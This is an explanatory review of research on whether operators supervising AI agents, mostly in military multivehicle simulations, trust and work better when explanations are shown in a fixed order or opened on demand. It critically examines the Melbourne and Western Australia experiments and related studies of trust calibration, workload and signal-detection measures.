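# Explanations on Request or in a Fixed Order: How an AI Agent's Explanations Affect Operator Trust and Workload

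## What does it mean to explain an agent's decision on request or in a fixed order?

In supervisory control, a person called the operator oversees automated systems that do most of the work. The system is often an agent, meaning software or a robot that recommends or carries out actions towards a goal. The operator has to decide whether to accept what the agent proposes, and designers try to help by displaying information about the agent's inputs, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Researchers call this information "transparency". Much of their work has a military setting, with one operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles.

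Designers must decide what an explanation contains and how the operator gets to it. Under sequential transparency, the operator must step through the explanation in a set order. Under demand-driven transparency, the operator opens only the parts they want, in any order. The terms come from two papers by Vered, Howe and colleagues. The first appeared in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of an OZCHI workshop in Melbourne. The second, the journal article *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (2020), compared the two modes in a multivehicle simulation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of the field, still listed as an open question whether operators do best with continuous, sequential or on-demand information.

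An invented case shows the difference. An operator guards an offshore platform with two drones and an uncrewed patrol boat. An unidentified vessel approaches. The agent recommends Plan A, which sends the nearer drone, over Plan B, which sends the boat. Its explanation has three parts:

- Inputs: the vessel's position, the fuel in each vehicle, a wind reading of 15 knots.
- Reasoning: the wind will slow the drone and raise its fuel use, but the drone will still arrive before the boat.
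- Prediction: arrival in nine minutes, with an 85% chance of meeting the vessel in time.

With sequential transparency, the operator clicks through the inputs, the reasoning and the prediction, in that order, before deciding. Every operator sees the same screens at every alert. With demand-driven transparency, the same three parts are in separate tabs, and the operator chooses which to open. One operator opens the prediction, finds nine minutes optimistic, checks the inputs, notices that the wind reading is an hour old, and picks Plan B without looking at the reasoning. Another operator reads only the prediction, likes it, and accepts Plan A without seeing the old wind reading. A fixed order would have shown the second operator that reading, but the operator might still have missed it.

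The OZCHI workshop paper describes roughly this trade-off. It argues that a fixed order gives all operators the same knowledge and shows them the facts that should influence the decision, but that a sequence designed for the least informed operator wastes the others' time.

### The layers of an explanation

The three parts of the invented explanation follow the three levels in the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on. The levels are perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Two later models use these levels to specify what an agent should display. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model dates from 2014, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) restates and extends it. The Endsley-based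 Transparency Model of Vered and colleagues adds a level 0.

| Level | Situation awareness: what the operator grasps | SAT model: what the agent displays | Endsley-based Transparency Model: what the agent displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | The decision, with no explanation |
| 1 | The facts (perception) | Current state, goals, intentions and plans | The input, as the agent registered it |
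| 2 | What the facts mean (comprehension) | Reasoning, and the constraints on the plan | Immediate inferences from the input |
| 3 | What comes next (projection) | Predicted outcomes, chances of success, uncertainty | Predicted events and how uncertain they are |

The columns look similar, but they can place the same information at different levels. In the SAT model, "send the nearer drone to intercept" is level 1 information because it is the agent's plan. In the Endsley-based model, the bare plan is level 0, and level 1 begins with the wind reading. In practice, a single level can also cover more than one kind of information. Chen and colleagues describe a robot mule, built to carry supplies for an infantry squad, whose level 1 display covered both its goal and its understanding of its surroundings.

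Labels such as "low" and "high" transparency have the same problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the low display roughly matched SAT level 1, showing how heavily the agent weighted each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and discoverability. The high display added both levels 2 and 3, including the weather factors behind each score. An operator with that "low" display already knows more than one who sees only a decision, so the size of the step from "low" to "high" differs between laboratories.

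The table also contains a theoretical disagreement that bears on the choice between a set order and free choice. Endsley's levels are hierarchical, with comprehension building on perception and projection building on comprehension. Chen and colleagues describe the SAT levels as independent, so that a display could offer predictions without reasons. A fixed order of inputs, reasoning and prediction has some merit if understanding has to build from the bottom up, but it looks wasteful if the levels can stand alone. Even if the hierarchy holds, the first screen may be redundant for an operator who has been watching the map for an hour and has already perceived what it shows. The experiments that Chen and colleagues review do little to settle the disagreement. With the robot mule and with an agent that planned missions, the researchers showed level 1, then levels 1 and 2, then all three. They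 never showed level 3 by itself, which an operator with tabs is free to open.

There is also no agreement on which level should include uncertainty. The SAT model puts it in level 3, with the predictions. The National Academies committee draws on a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty by level into uncertainty about the data, how the system combined them, the forecast, and whether the chosen action will work. The stale wind reading is an example of uncertainty about the data. If a display shows only one "85% likely" at the end, the operator may not be able to tell which kind of uncertainty is the problem.

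*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) treats the SAT levels and a pair of dimensions proposed by Joseph Lyons in 2013 as the two main approaches in the literature. Lyons's dimensions are the information the human receives about the robot and the robot's awareness of the humans around it. Explanations of a recommended plan fall almost wholly under the first dimension. The National Academies committee separates display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a backward-looking account of the reasons for an action or recommendation. The committee expects long explanations to help mainly when there is time to absorb them, either before a decision or in a review afterwards. The drone example mixes both kinds, since the operator gets reasons for a plan while the vessel is still closing in.

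Sources differ on whether transparency describes the interface or the operator. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition that makes it a quality of the interface. A review by the DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, uses the term for the operator's awareness of what the agent does and intends. A sequence of three screens that has run without the operator reading them is transparent by the first definition but not by the second.

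### Who controls the explanation, how much of it, and in what order

Sequential and demand-driven transparency are two of five arrangements that recur in the literature. They differ in who controls what appears, how much operators see, and the order in which they read it.

| Mode | Who controls it | How much the operator sees | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The designer | All of it, every time | Set by the designer |
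| Demand-driven | The operator | Anything from nothing to all of it | The operator's choice |
| Fixed | The designer | A constant amount, low or high, always on display | Free |
| Adaptable | The operator | A low or a high amount, chosen case by case | Free within that amount |
| Adaptive | The system | The amount the system selects | Usually free |

With fixed transparency, the designer sets how much information the operator sees, but not the order in which the operator reads it. Fixed transparency is easy to confuse with sequential transparency because the designer decides in both. An operator with a fixed high-transparency display has everything on one screen and can look at any part first, or at nothing. A result about fixed high transparency therefore does not carry over to a forced sequence without further argument.

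Adaptable and demand-driven transparency both let the operator choose what to see, and Tatasciore and colleagues count the demand-driven condition of Vered and colleagues as a form of adaptable transparency. But an adaptable display offers only a choice between low and high transparency, while tabs let the operator open the prediction and skip the reasons. The timing of the choice also differed between the two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. In the first, participants chose low or high after a six-second preview of the mission, before the agent's recommendation appeared. In the second, they saw the recommendation with the low display and could click for more at any point, so only in this experiment could they ask for reasons because a particular recommendation looked odd.

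With adaptive transparency, the operator again has no choice. For instance, the system of Akash and colleagues selects low, medium or high transparency based on a running estimate of the operator's trust and workload.

Comparing sequential with demand-driven transparency therefore changes every factor in the table at once. If operators with tabs report more trust, they may like being in control, they may have been spared material they did not need, or the order they chose may suit the way they think. A two-way comparison can show that one arrangement does better overall, but not which factor caused the difference.

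### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people to report it. Tatasciore and colleagues had participants rate six statements from 1 to 5, including one that the agent is a competent performer. Reliance is behaviour, measured by whether the operator follows the agent's advice. (Akash and colleagues call agreeing with a recommendation "compliance" and use "reliance" for letting a machine act.) Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but an operator can distrust an agent and still follow it for lack of time to check, or trust it and still overrule it after noticing an old wind reading.

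Calibration is how well an operator's trust or reliance matches the agent's reliability. Over-reliance leads to misuse, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance leads to disuse, which means rejecting correct advice. More trust is an improvement only if the operator trusted the agent too little before. A questionnaire alone can't show whether trust is calibrated, because an average of 4 out of 5 on a trust scale is not in the same units as an agent being right 80% of the time.

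Acceptance rates are also misleading, although they look more promising because they are percentages. Two operators might each accept 80% of the advice from an agent that is right 80% of the time. A careful operator could accept all the correct recommendations and no others, and so make no mistakes. A careless one who accepts four in five at random would decide correctly 68% of the time, which is worse than accepting everything.

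The important measure is which recommendations the operator accepts. Chen and colleagues use it when they say that trust in an experiment by Mercado and colleagues was best calibrated where operators accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. Strictly, this is a finding about reliance. That seems more useful than a finding about how operators felt about the agent, but it doesn't tell us what they felt.

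### Measuring workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The best-known measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire operators fill in after a block of work. They rate six aspects from 0 to 100: mental, physical and temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. Then, for each of the fifteen possible pairs of aspects, they choose the one that contributed more to the load. An aspect's weight is the number of times it is chosen, from 0 to 5, and the score is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by 15. For example, an operator might rate mental demand 70 (weight 5), effort 60 (4), temporal demand 50 (3), frustration 30 (2), performance 40 (1) and physical demand 5 (0). The weighted sum is 350 + 240 + 150 + 60 + 40 + 0 = 840, so the score is 840 / 15 = 56.

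A single workload score for a whole block hides peaks in workload, depends on the operator's memory, and can't separate the effort of reading an explanation from the effort of deciding whether to ask for one. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, one NASA-TLX rating covered a block that mixed low and high displays, so it couldn't separate the workload of one display type from that of the other.

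In their second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues switched to the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, a single rating from 1 to 10 that participants had five seconds to give after every trial. These ratings capture changes from case to case, but they don't distinguish between kinds of load, and giving them is a small extra task. Operators who could choose their display reported higher workload on the NASA-TLX in the first experiment, but the trial-by-trial ratings in the second showed no reliable difference. Tatasciore and colleagues think the change in measurement may partly explain this. The second experiment also dropped the preview and the compulsory choice before each mission, which could also explain the different results.

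Akash and colleagues rely on response time because their system has to adjust during the task, when operators can't fill in a survey every few seconds. They treat trust and workload as hidden states and infer them from the operator's behavior, assuming that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time. This assumption keeps the model small enough to fit with a modest amount of data, but it is rather strong as a claim about psychology. In an experiment by Stowers and colleagues that Chen and colleagues review, response times rose with more transparency, probably because participants were reading the extra material, but rated workload did not rise.

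Response time is weak evidence of mental workload when one of the modes is sequential. Clicking through three screens takes time even for an operator who finds the task easy, so the procedure itself accounts for part of any speed advantage for demand-driven transparency. Faster decisions are still useful when a vessel is approaching.

### Telling good advice from bad

For the quality of decisions, researchers have borrowed from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about picking out signals from noise. The "signal" is a correct recommendation. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect ones that the operator rejects, and F, the false alarm rate, is the remainder: the share of wrong advice accepted. Two quantities follow:

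d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells good advice from bad, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, measures the operator's overall tendency to agree or disagree with advice, whether it is good or bad. Negative values mean a tendency to agree.

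Take another invented case, with 50 recommendations of which 40 are correct and 10 are not.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 36 of 40 (H = 0.90) | 38 of 40 (H = 0.95) |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 6 of 10 (F = 0.40) | 5 of 10 (F = 0.50) |
| Correct decisions in total | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| d′ | about 1.54 | about 1.65 |
| c | about −0.51 | about −0.82 |

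Operator 2 makes more correct decisions and has the higher d′, but catches fewer of the agent's errors. An experimenter who reported only accuracy, or only sensitivity, would conclude that Operator 2's display was better. But if the operator's job is to stop the agent's mistakes, Operator 1 does it better.

Which operator is the better supervisor depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Operator 1 rejects four good plans and accepts four bad ones, while Operator 2 rejects two good plans and accepts five bad ones. Their mistakes do equal harm in total if accepting a bad plan is exactly twice as harmful as rejecting a good one. If it is more than twice as harmful, Operator 1 is better. When a bad plan means that a patrol misses a hostile vessel, accepting it is presumably much more than twice as harmful.

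Some bias towards agreement (a negative c) is sensible when an agent is right four times in five. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c for someone with Operator 2's sensitivity is about −0.84 under the standard theory, almost exactly Operator 2's own value. One has to look at the correct rejection rate and the stakes to tell whether an explanation that pushed operators towards agreeing made them gullible.

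These measures are also unreliable when the agent seldom errs. With ten wrong recommendations, one more rejection by Operator 2 would raise d′ from 1.65 to 1.90. And z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so d′ can't be calculated for an operator who accepts everything. Tatasciore and colleagues use a common correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of correct or incorrect recommendations. For an operator who accepts all 50 recommendations, this gives H = 0.9875 and F = 0.95, and so a d′ of about 0.60, even though the operator has not distinguished good plans from bad ones.

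## What did the first direct comparison find?

Vered and colleagues at the University of Melbourne found that operators who could choose which parts of the explanation to open trusted the agent more and decided faster than operators who had to step through all of it. Their decisions were about equally good. The DST Group and the Defence Science Institute, a Victorian state government initiative, funded the researchers. The figures below come from their 2018 workshop paper, and the claims in the abstract of their 2020 journal article differ slightly.

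### The experiment

In the version that the OZCHI workshop paper describes, the participants were 36 undergraduate and graduate students, who needed good English but no prior knowledge of the task. They used a range of unmanned vehicles to keep watch over onshore and offshore assets, following standard protocols and responding to alerts. The researchers made the scenario complex enough that the students would have to rely on advice. Each time, the agent offered two plans, and the student either picked the one that best served the mission's objectives or indicated that neither was suitable.

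The agent's explanation appeared in tabs at the top right of the screen, divided into the levels of the Endsley-based model. One version of the experiment was demand-driven, with explanations given on request, and the other was sequential, with explanations given in a fixed order. Neither version left out the explanation or showed all of it on one screen.

The researchers argued that people reach decisions in different ways, so operators who pick their own information should get an explanation that suits them. They expected choice to lower workload and raise trust, though they granted that a fixed order shows everyone the critical facts.

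| Measure | Demand-driven | Sequential | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (%) | 55.00 | 50.56 | 0.31 |
| Response time | 55.46 | 64.99 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

The p column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two modes were equivalent. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only response time and trust differed. The researchers are inconsistent about the other two measures, performance and usability. They write in their introduction that both stayed the same, which the figures support, but they write in their results section that performance improved and that students found the system "much easier to use".

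Even saying that performance "stayed the same" is a bit strong, because scores varied a lot between students, with standard deviations of 26.87 and 21.24 points. If 18 students used each version (the paper doesn't give the split), the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse with demand-driven transparency to about 21 points better. An experiment of this size could easily miss a serious loss in decision quality. The task was also hard. If performance means the share of correct choices, students were right about half the time, compared with a third for random picks from three options.

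Students with demand-driven transparency took about 15% less time to respond. The table in the workshop paper labels response time as a percentage, without explaining what it is a percentage of. It could be the share of the available time, or the label could be a mistake for seconds, but the relative difference is the same either way.

The p-values are hard to reproduce. With 18 students per version, an ordinary t-test on the usability scores and their standard deviations (1.28 and 1.25) gives a p of about 0.8, not the reported 0.25. The researchers may have counted each questionnaire answer as a separate observation, which would make 36 people look like several hundred data points. If they did the same with the trust questionnaire, the trust result is less certain than its p of 0.01 suggests.

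In the abstract of the journal article, Vered and colleagues again report higher trust. They add that demand-driven transparency maintained performance and usability and "at times" improved them, which suggests gains in only some comparisons. Tatasciore and colleagues, summarising the article, describe decision accuracy as similar in the two modes. It seems safest to conclude that demand-driven transparency increased trust and sped up decisions, but that better decisions remain unproven.

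### What happens when people control the flow of information

The researchers cite a study of shoppers to support the idea that control should reduce workload and improve trust. In *Controlling the Information Flow*, Ariely (2000) ran five experiments in which people rated cameras without advice from an agent. In most of the experiments, participants rated on behalf of an imaginary client and knew how much weight the client gave each feature: lens (85), body (70), shutter (55) and engine (40). This gave each camera a correct rating between 0 and 100, so Ariely could measure how far off each participant was.

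The first experiment used 36 participants in pairs. One member of each pair had three minutes to click through the scores of three cameras, choosing which to view and for how long. The other watched the same scores in the same order with the same timing, which is called a yoked design. The average error was 11.6 points for those who chose and 18.7 for those who watched. Both members of a pair saw the same information, so the amount of information can't explain the gap.

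In the second experiment people rated cameras by their own preferences, and those in control were again more consistent. The third, with 144 participants, looked for the source of the benefit by adding two groups:

| What participants could do | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Choose each piece of information as they went along | 12.85 |
| Set their own order in advance, then watch | 21.75 |
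| Watch someone else's order, with a map of it beforehand | 21.87 |
| Watch someone else's order, without a map | 21.99 |

Setting the order in advance had almost no benefit. People did better only when they could react to what they had just read, as the operator in the drone example does by checking the wind reading after finding nine minutes optimistic.

Participants who set their own order in advance did no better than those who watched a stranger's. This fits poorly with the argument that choice helps because people have different ways of deciding, which predicts that setting their own order would have helped. The finding supports a different argument for demand-driven transparency, that one part of an explanation can raise a question that another part answers. If this carries over to operators, a system that let each operator save a favourite sequence and then enforced it would gain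 little over a single sequence for everyone.

Ariely also found that controlling the flow of information could initially hurt performance. In the fourth experiment, 72 participants rated six sets of three cameras. For half the participants, each score was replaced by three numbers that they had to add up. Control helped from the start when people saw single scores, but when they had to add, those in control initially did worse than those who watched and overtook them only with practice. Ariely's explanation is that managing the flow of information is itself a task, which competes with understanding the information.

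The students in Melbourne were novices at a difficult task, and this account predicts that choice will hurt such novices at first. The workshop paper gives only one average for each mode, so it would not show an early disadvantage followed by a later advantage. Operators with months of practice might benefit from choice more than the students did, but even they could be much like novices when handling a rare kind of alert.

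At the end of the fourth experiment, people in control liked the interface more than people who watched (66.1 against 36.7) and were more confident in their own ratings (74.7 against 55.3), whether or not they had to add up the scores. This is Ariely's closest result to a finding about trust, but it is only loosely related, because confidence in their own judgement could make operators think better of the agent that supplied the information or feel less need for the agent.

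In the fifth experiment, 40 participants rated the cameras and then took an unannounced memory test, in which they put the scores from the last set back in their places. Those in control got 50% right, compared with 24% for those who watched the same scores. The participants in control were also better at predicting how one feature of a camera related to the others. A set order can ensure that every operator sees a critical fact, but this helps less if operators remember little of what they see.

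The difference between sequential and demand-driven transparency should be smaller than the difference between Ariely's groups, for two reasons. His watchers could not control the pace, whereas operators who click through a sequence can usually stop and think. His watchers also saw information in the order another participant had chosen, and a designer who knows the task should be able to choose a better one.

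### Did control help, or did operators just see less?

Ariely's first experiment varied control while holding the information constant, whereas the Melbourne experiment let both vary. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants in the demand-driven condition selected high transparency on 68% of trials, while those in the sequential condition saw the whole explanation. Operators with a choice therefore made their decisions with less of the explanation on about a third of trials.

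Skipping the fuller explanation could account for the whole difference in speed. Suppose the 68% also holds for the students in the workshop version, so that they skipped the fuller explanation on 32% of trials. Response times were 15% shorter on average. If skipping cut the time for those trials by 46%, the average would fall by 0.32 × 46%, or about 15%, even if choice made no difference on the remaining trials. A saving of 46% is plausible if reading takes up much of the time. People would then be deciding faster because they read less, which a designer could also achieve by writing a shorter explanation.

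The trust result has the same problem. Operators who open fewer tabs have fewer chances to notice something wrong, such as a wind reading that is an hour old, and may trust the agent more because they know less about it. Or choice may have done nothing for trust, and the forced steps may have lowered it because students resented clicking through material they didn't need. If the study had included a group that saw the full explanation on one screen, and its trust ratings had matched those of the demand-driven group, the forced sequence would be the likely cause of the difference.

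The demand-driven display gives operators a choice and also less to read. Separating these two effects doesn't matter much for deciding which display to install. If operators decide as well in less time with the demand-driven display, that is a reason to prefer it. The separation matters for applying the result elsewhere, because the comparison doesn't show that choice would still help if the explanation were three lines long, or if operators in both modes had to read everything.

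A yoked version of the experiment could separate the two. Each operator in the sequential group would step through only the parts that a partner in the demand-driven group had opened for the same alert. Any remaining difference in trust or speed would come from control. However, the sequential operator would see parts chosen to settle someone else's doubts, as Ariely's watchers did. Another group could be required to open every tab, but in any order, which would show whether choosing the order helps when the amount is the same.

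### Lower workload and better trust

The researchers write in the introduction to the OZCHI workshop paper that demand-driven transparency reduced workload, but they report no workload questionnaire. The only measure that could support the claim is response time, which they label as efficiency in the table caption.

Response time is weak evidence of workload, because clicking through a sequence takes time however easy the task is. Ariely's fourth experiment is another reason for doubt, since deciding what to look at was itself demanding when the material was difficult. In the journal abstract, Vered and colleagues mention avoiding information overload as a motivation, but they don't list lower workload among the results. Tatasciore and colleagues don't list it in their summary either, and they went on to predict that choosing would increase workload. The workshop paper's claim is best read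 as a hypothesis.

Vered and colleagues assume that operators underuse agents because they don't trust them enough. If that was true of these students, a trust rating of 4.04 is better than one of 3.66. But the workshop paper doesn't report how often the agent's plans were suitable, so we can't compare the ratings with the agent's reliability.

The overall performance score can't show whether choice made trust more accurate, because it combines three kinds of mistake. A student could choose the worse of two plans, accept a plan when neither was suitable, or reject both when one was suitable. Students who trusted the agent too much would make more mistakes of the second kind and fewer of the third, so their total could stay the same. We would also need to know how often students in each group answered "neither" and how often that answer was correct.

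## Did later experiments confirm the advantage of letting operators choose?

Later experiments mostly did not confirm the advantage. In two experiments from the University of Western Australia, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose between a short explanation and a fuller one. The students were no better at telling good advice from bad than when the display was fixed. The gain in trust that Vered and colleagues had reported appeared in only one experiment, and only in comparison with the fixed short explanation.

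### The vehicle task

On each mission, participants sent one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, discoverability and fuel use (lower was better), and a percentage showed how much each score mattered for that mission. Symbols on the map marked conditions such as rain, which changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its route. A recommender labeled the vehicle it calculated to be better as Plan A, and participants either agreed or picked Plan B. The recommender was right on 80% of missions. Participants knew only that it was highly reliable but not perfect, though they got feedback after every mission.

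The low-transparency display showed only the weightings. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the recommender rated better on each score, and bar graphs of how it had reached those ratings. Labels above each bar listed the conditions the recommender had used and the amount it had added or subtracted for them.

This let participants spot the recommender's mistakes by comparing the graphs with the map. For example, if rain should have raised a vehicle's fuel score from 30 to 40 but the recommender failed to account for it, the bar would still be at 30, with no rain symbol above it. Participants then had to work out whether the mistake mattered, because on a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the recommender made an error too small to change its choice.

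In Experiment 1, 73 students completed 150 missions. In one block of 100, the computer randomly mixed low and high displays. In the other block of 50, participants chose a display for each mission after the six-second preview and then had 24 seconds to decide. They also rated each mission's difficulty after the preview. A label marked each mission as low or high risk. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and they lost more of it for a wrong choice on a high-risk mission.

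The fuller display did not help these students tell good advice from bad, although it had in the laboratory's earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that the preview and the mixing of displays were responsible, so they ran Experiment 2 with 88 new students and a design closer to the earlier one. It had no preview, difficulty ratings or risk labels, and the low, high and adaptable displays each had a separate block of 50 missions. In the adaptable block, participants could now ask for the high display at any time.

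### What the students chose to see

Participants selected high transparency on 39% of missions in Experiment 1 and 43% in Experiment 2. The extra material appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen, so they had little practical reason to avoid it. The researchers designed it this way because participants in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask for it.

Participants differed widely in how often they selected high transparency, which the averages don't show. In Experiment 1, 12 participants (16.4%) never selected it and 4 always did. In Experiment 2, 21 (23.9%) never did and 12 always did. For those who never selected it, the adaptable block was the same as a low-transparency block except that it offered an option they didn't use.

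Operators who varied their choice asked for more transparency when a mission looked hard. In Experiment 1, they rated the difficulty of missions before choosing, and those for which they chose high transparency averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The harder missions included those where two scores mattered equally (such as 40%, 40% and 20%) rather than one score dominating (such as 80%, 10% and 10%).

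Risk did not reliably affect how often participants chose high transparency, which they selected on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. The researchers doubt that participants ignored the risk labels, because the same bonus scheme had led people to check advice more in an earlier experiment. Still, losing part of a small bonus is a weak stand-in for losing a vehicle or a life, and professional operators may respond to risk differently.

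### Did choosing improve their decisions?

The table compares the adaptable display with the fixed ones. The effect size d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher than fixed low (d = 0.35), same as fixed high | Higher than fixed low (d = 0.25), no reliable difference from fixed high |
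| Correct rejection rate | No difference | No difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | No difference | No difference |
| Bias towards agreeing | Stronger than fixed low (d = 0.34), no reliable difference from fixed high | No reliable difference |
| Time for correct decisions | No difference | No difference |
| Workload | Higher than in the fixed block | No reliable difference |
| Trust | No difference from the fixed block | Higher than fixed low (d = 0.24), same as fixed high |

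The improvement in hit rate was small. In Experiment 1, participants accepted 88% of correct recommendations with the fixed low display, 91% with the adaptable display and 92% with the fixed high display. In a block with 40 correct recommendations, they made about one more hit with the adaptable display than with the fixed low one. Participants were also more inclined to agree regardless of the advice, which alone raises the hit rate, so the extra hit is poor evidence that they understood the advice better.

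The adaptable results fell roughly between those for the fixed low and fixed high displays, as we would expect if having a choice did nothing, because participants saw a mixture of the two displays. In Experiment 1, the gain in hits over the fixed low display was 0.35 with the adaptable display and 0.43 with the fixed high one. In Experiment 2, the gains were 0.25 and 0.46. So participants got between half and four-fifths of the fuller display's effect on hits while opening it on about two missions in five. They might have got more than two-fifths of the effect because they opened it where it helped most, but these estimates are too rough to tell. The bias in Experiment 1 was also in between, with an average c of −0.30 for fixed low, −0.42 for adaptable and −0.48 for fixed high.

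The trust result in Experiment 2 looks similar. Compared with the fixed low display, trust was higher by d = 0.24 when participants could choose (p = 0.03) and by d = 0.21 when the fuller display was always shown (p = 0.051). Only the first effect is significant at the 0.05 level, but the two are nearly the same size. A direct comparison found no detectable difference in trust between adaptable and fixed high transparency. With 88 participants, an advantage for choice of more than about 0.3 standard deviations would be hard to reconcile with that result. Participants may have trusted the recommender more because they could see its reasons, whether or not they had to ask for them.

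The workload results of the two experiments may differ less than they appear to in the table, because the overall test in Experiment 2 gave a p of exactly 0.050, which the researchers counted as no effect.

### Why might choice have failed to help?

Tatasciore and colleagues expected choice to help because people who ask for information presumably value it and should read it more carefully. They suggest their participants may have been poor judges of when they needed it. For example, a mission can look easy even though the recommender has overlooked the rain. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, likewise found that people undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

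This explanation is hard to check with the data from the two experiments because the missions where participants selected high transparency were also the harder ones. They could do worse on those missions even if the display was helping them. The researchers therefore hesitate to say that participants asked for high transparency too rarely. The researchers propose giving operators an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on the operator's own record, and testing whether this leads to better requests and decisions.

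A simpler explanation for Experiment 1 is that the fuller display didn't improve sensitivity even when it was always on, so participants could hardly have gained by choosing it. This explanation is less convincing for Experiment 2. The overall test for sensitivity again fell short of significance (p = 0.07), but the difference between the fixed low and fixed high conditions was in line with the researchers' pooled analysis of their experiments, which showed a benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) had reported a benefit with the same kind of task, and *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2025) reported improvements in accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary of Tatasciore and colleagues begins with the claim that greater transparency improves accuracy.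 That claim comes from the pooled analysis, but a reader could easily mistake it for the result of the two new experiments.

Practice also mattered in Experiment 2. The three displays gave similar results in the first block, but by the last block, participants with the fixed high display had better sensitivity (d = 0.60) and decided faster than those with the fixed low display. Participants with the adaptable display did not differ reliably from either group, though their sensitivity seems to have been closer to that of the low group. Each group had only about 29 people, so the pattern could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, reading these graphs takes time to learn, and people who can skip them may learn more slowly.

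Ariely's camera experiments suggested that choice might hurt novices at first and help them later. Neither effect appeared here, but the students had about two and a half hours with the task, including training, and were still improving when they stopped. Experts might choose better, and unlike these students, they would also have other work to do at the same time. The researchers expect that people would ask for explanations more often if the recommender were less reliable. They also can't rule out that including an adaptable block weakened the benefit of the fixed high display, since every participant used all three conditions.

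### How does this fit with the Melbourne result?

Vered and colleagues compared choice with a forced sequence, while Tatasciore and colleagues compared it with displays that were always in view, which impose much less on the operator. The forced steps may therefore explain Vered and colleagues' result, but neither group compared a forced sequence with a display that was always in view.

The Melbourne operators also asked for high transparency in 68% of trials, compared with an average of 41% in the two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, so they gave up less of the explanation. They may have asked more because their task was difficult, since the later participants asked more when missions looked difficult. The later participants also had some of the recommender's reasoning on screen before they asked. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, because one comes from an interface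 with several tabs and the other from an interface with a single button.

A third comparison, with drivers, gives little support to explanation on request. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 people in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes asked them to take over. On the first drive, a small robot told them aloud what was happening and why. On the second, it told them only what was happening, but they could ask for more information up to twice per event.

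Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for the reasons. Drivers reported about the same trust on both drives and took over equally quickly, but they rated the second drive as requiring more effort. Eighteen of the 30 preferred to get the reasons straight away. Some of the others liked the shorter messages and the sense of control.

This experiment complicates the idea that forced steps were the problem in Melbourne. Drivers can't skip ahead in a spoken message, so hearing the reasons straight away was also sequential in a sense, yet most drivers preferred it. The messages were presumably short enough not to annoy them, and asking for more during a takeover uses time the driver may not have. One weakness is that the researchers always put the request version second, so that drivers would know what they could ask for. By then, drivers had already heard similar reasons and may have had less need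 to ask.

The one difference in drivers' behaviour appeared only on the second drive, when those whose robot gave inaccurate information a third of the time complied with fewer takeover requests than those whose robot was always accurate. But drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the whole experiment, so the finding depends on very few decisions.

Similar evidence comes from a study of choosing how much of a task to automate. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018), people detected visual and auditory targets with help from a machine. Some could choose among four levels of automation, and others were assigned one. Those who were assigned a level performed better. This evidence is only indirect, because choosing how much work a machine does is different from choosing how much it explains.

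No direct replication of the Melbourne comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. When Tatasciore and colleagues published in June 2025, they knew of no study besides the Melbourne one that had tested anything like adaptable transparency.

### Separating control from the amount of explanation

Neither laboratory separated the effect of having control from the effect of seeing less of the explanation. The yoked design from Ariely's camera study could separate them in the vehicle task by pairing each operator who chooses explanations with a partner who sees the same ones but can't choose.

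Both would do the same 50 missions. If the chooser selected high transparency on missions 3, 8 and 17, the partner would get the high display on those missions and the low display on the rest. In the version of Experiment 2, where people could click at any time, the partner's display would also have to change at the same second. A third group could get the high display equally often but on random missions. The comparisons would then be:

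| Comparison | What differs | What a better result for the first group would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers and yoked partners | Having control | Control helps even when the explanation is the same |
| Yoked partners and the random group | Which missions get the fuller display | Choosers pick useful missions |
| Fixed high group and yoked partners | How often the fuller display appears | Choosers ask too seldom |

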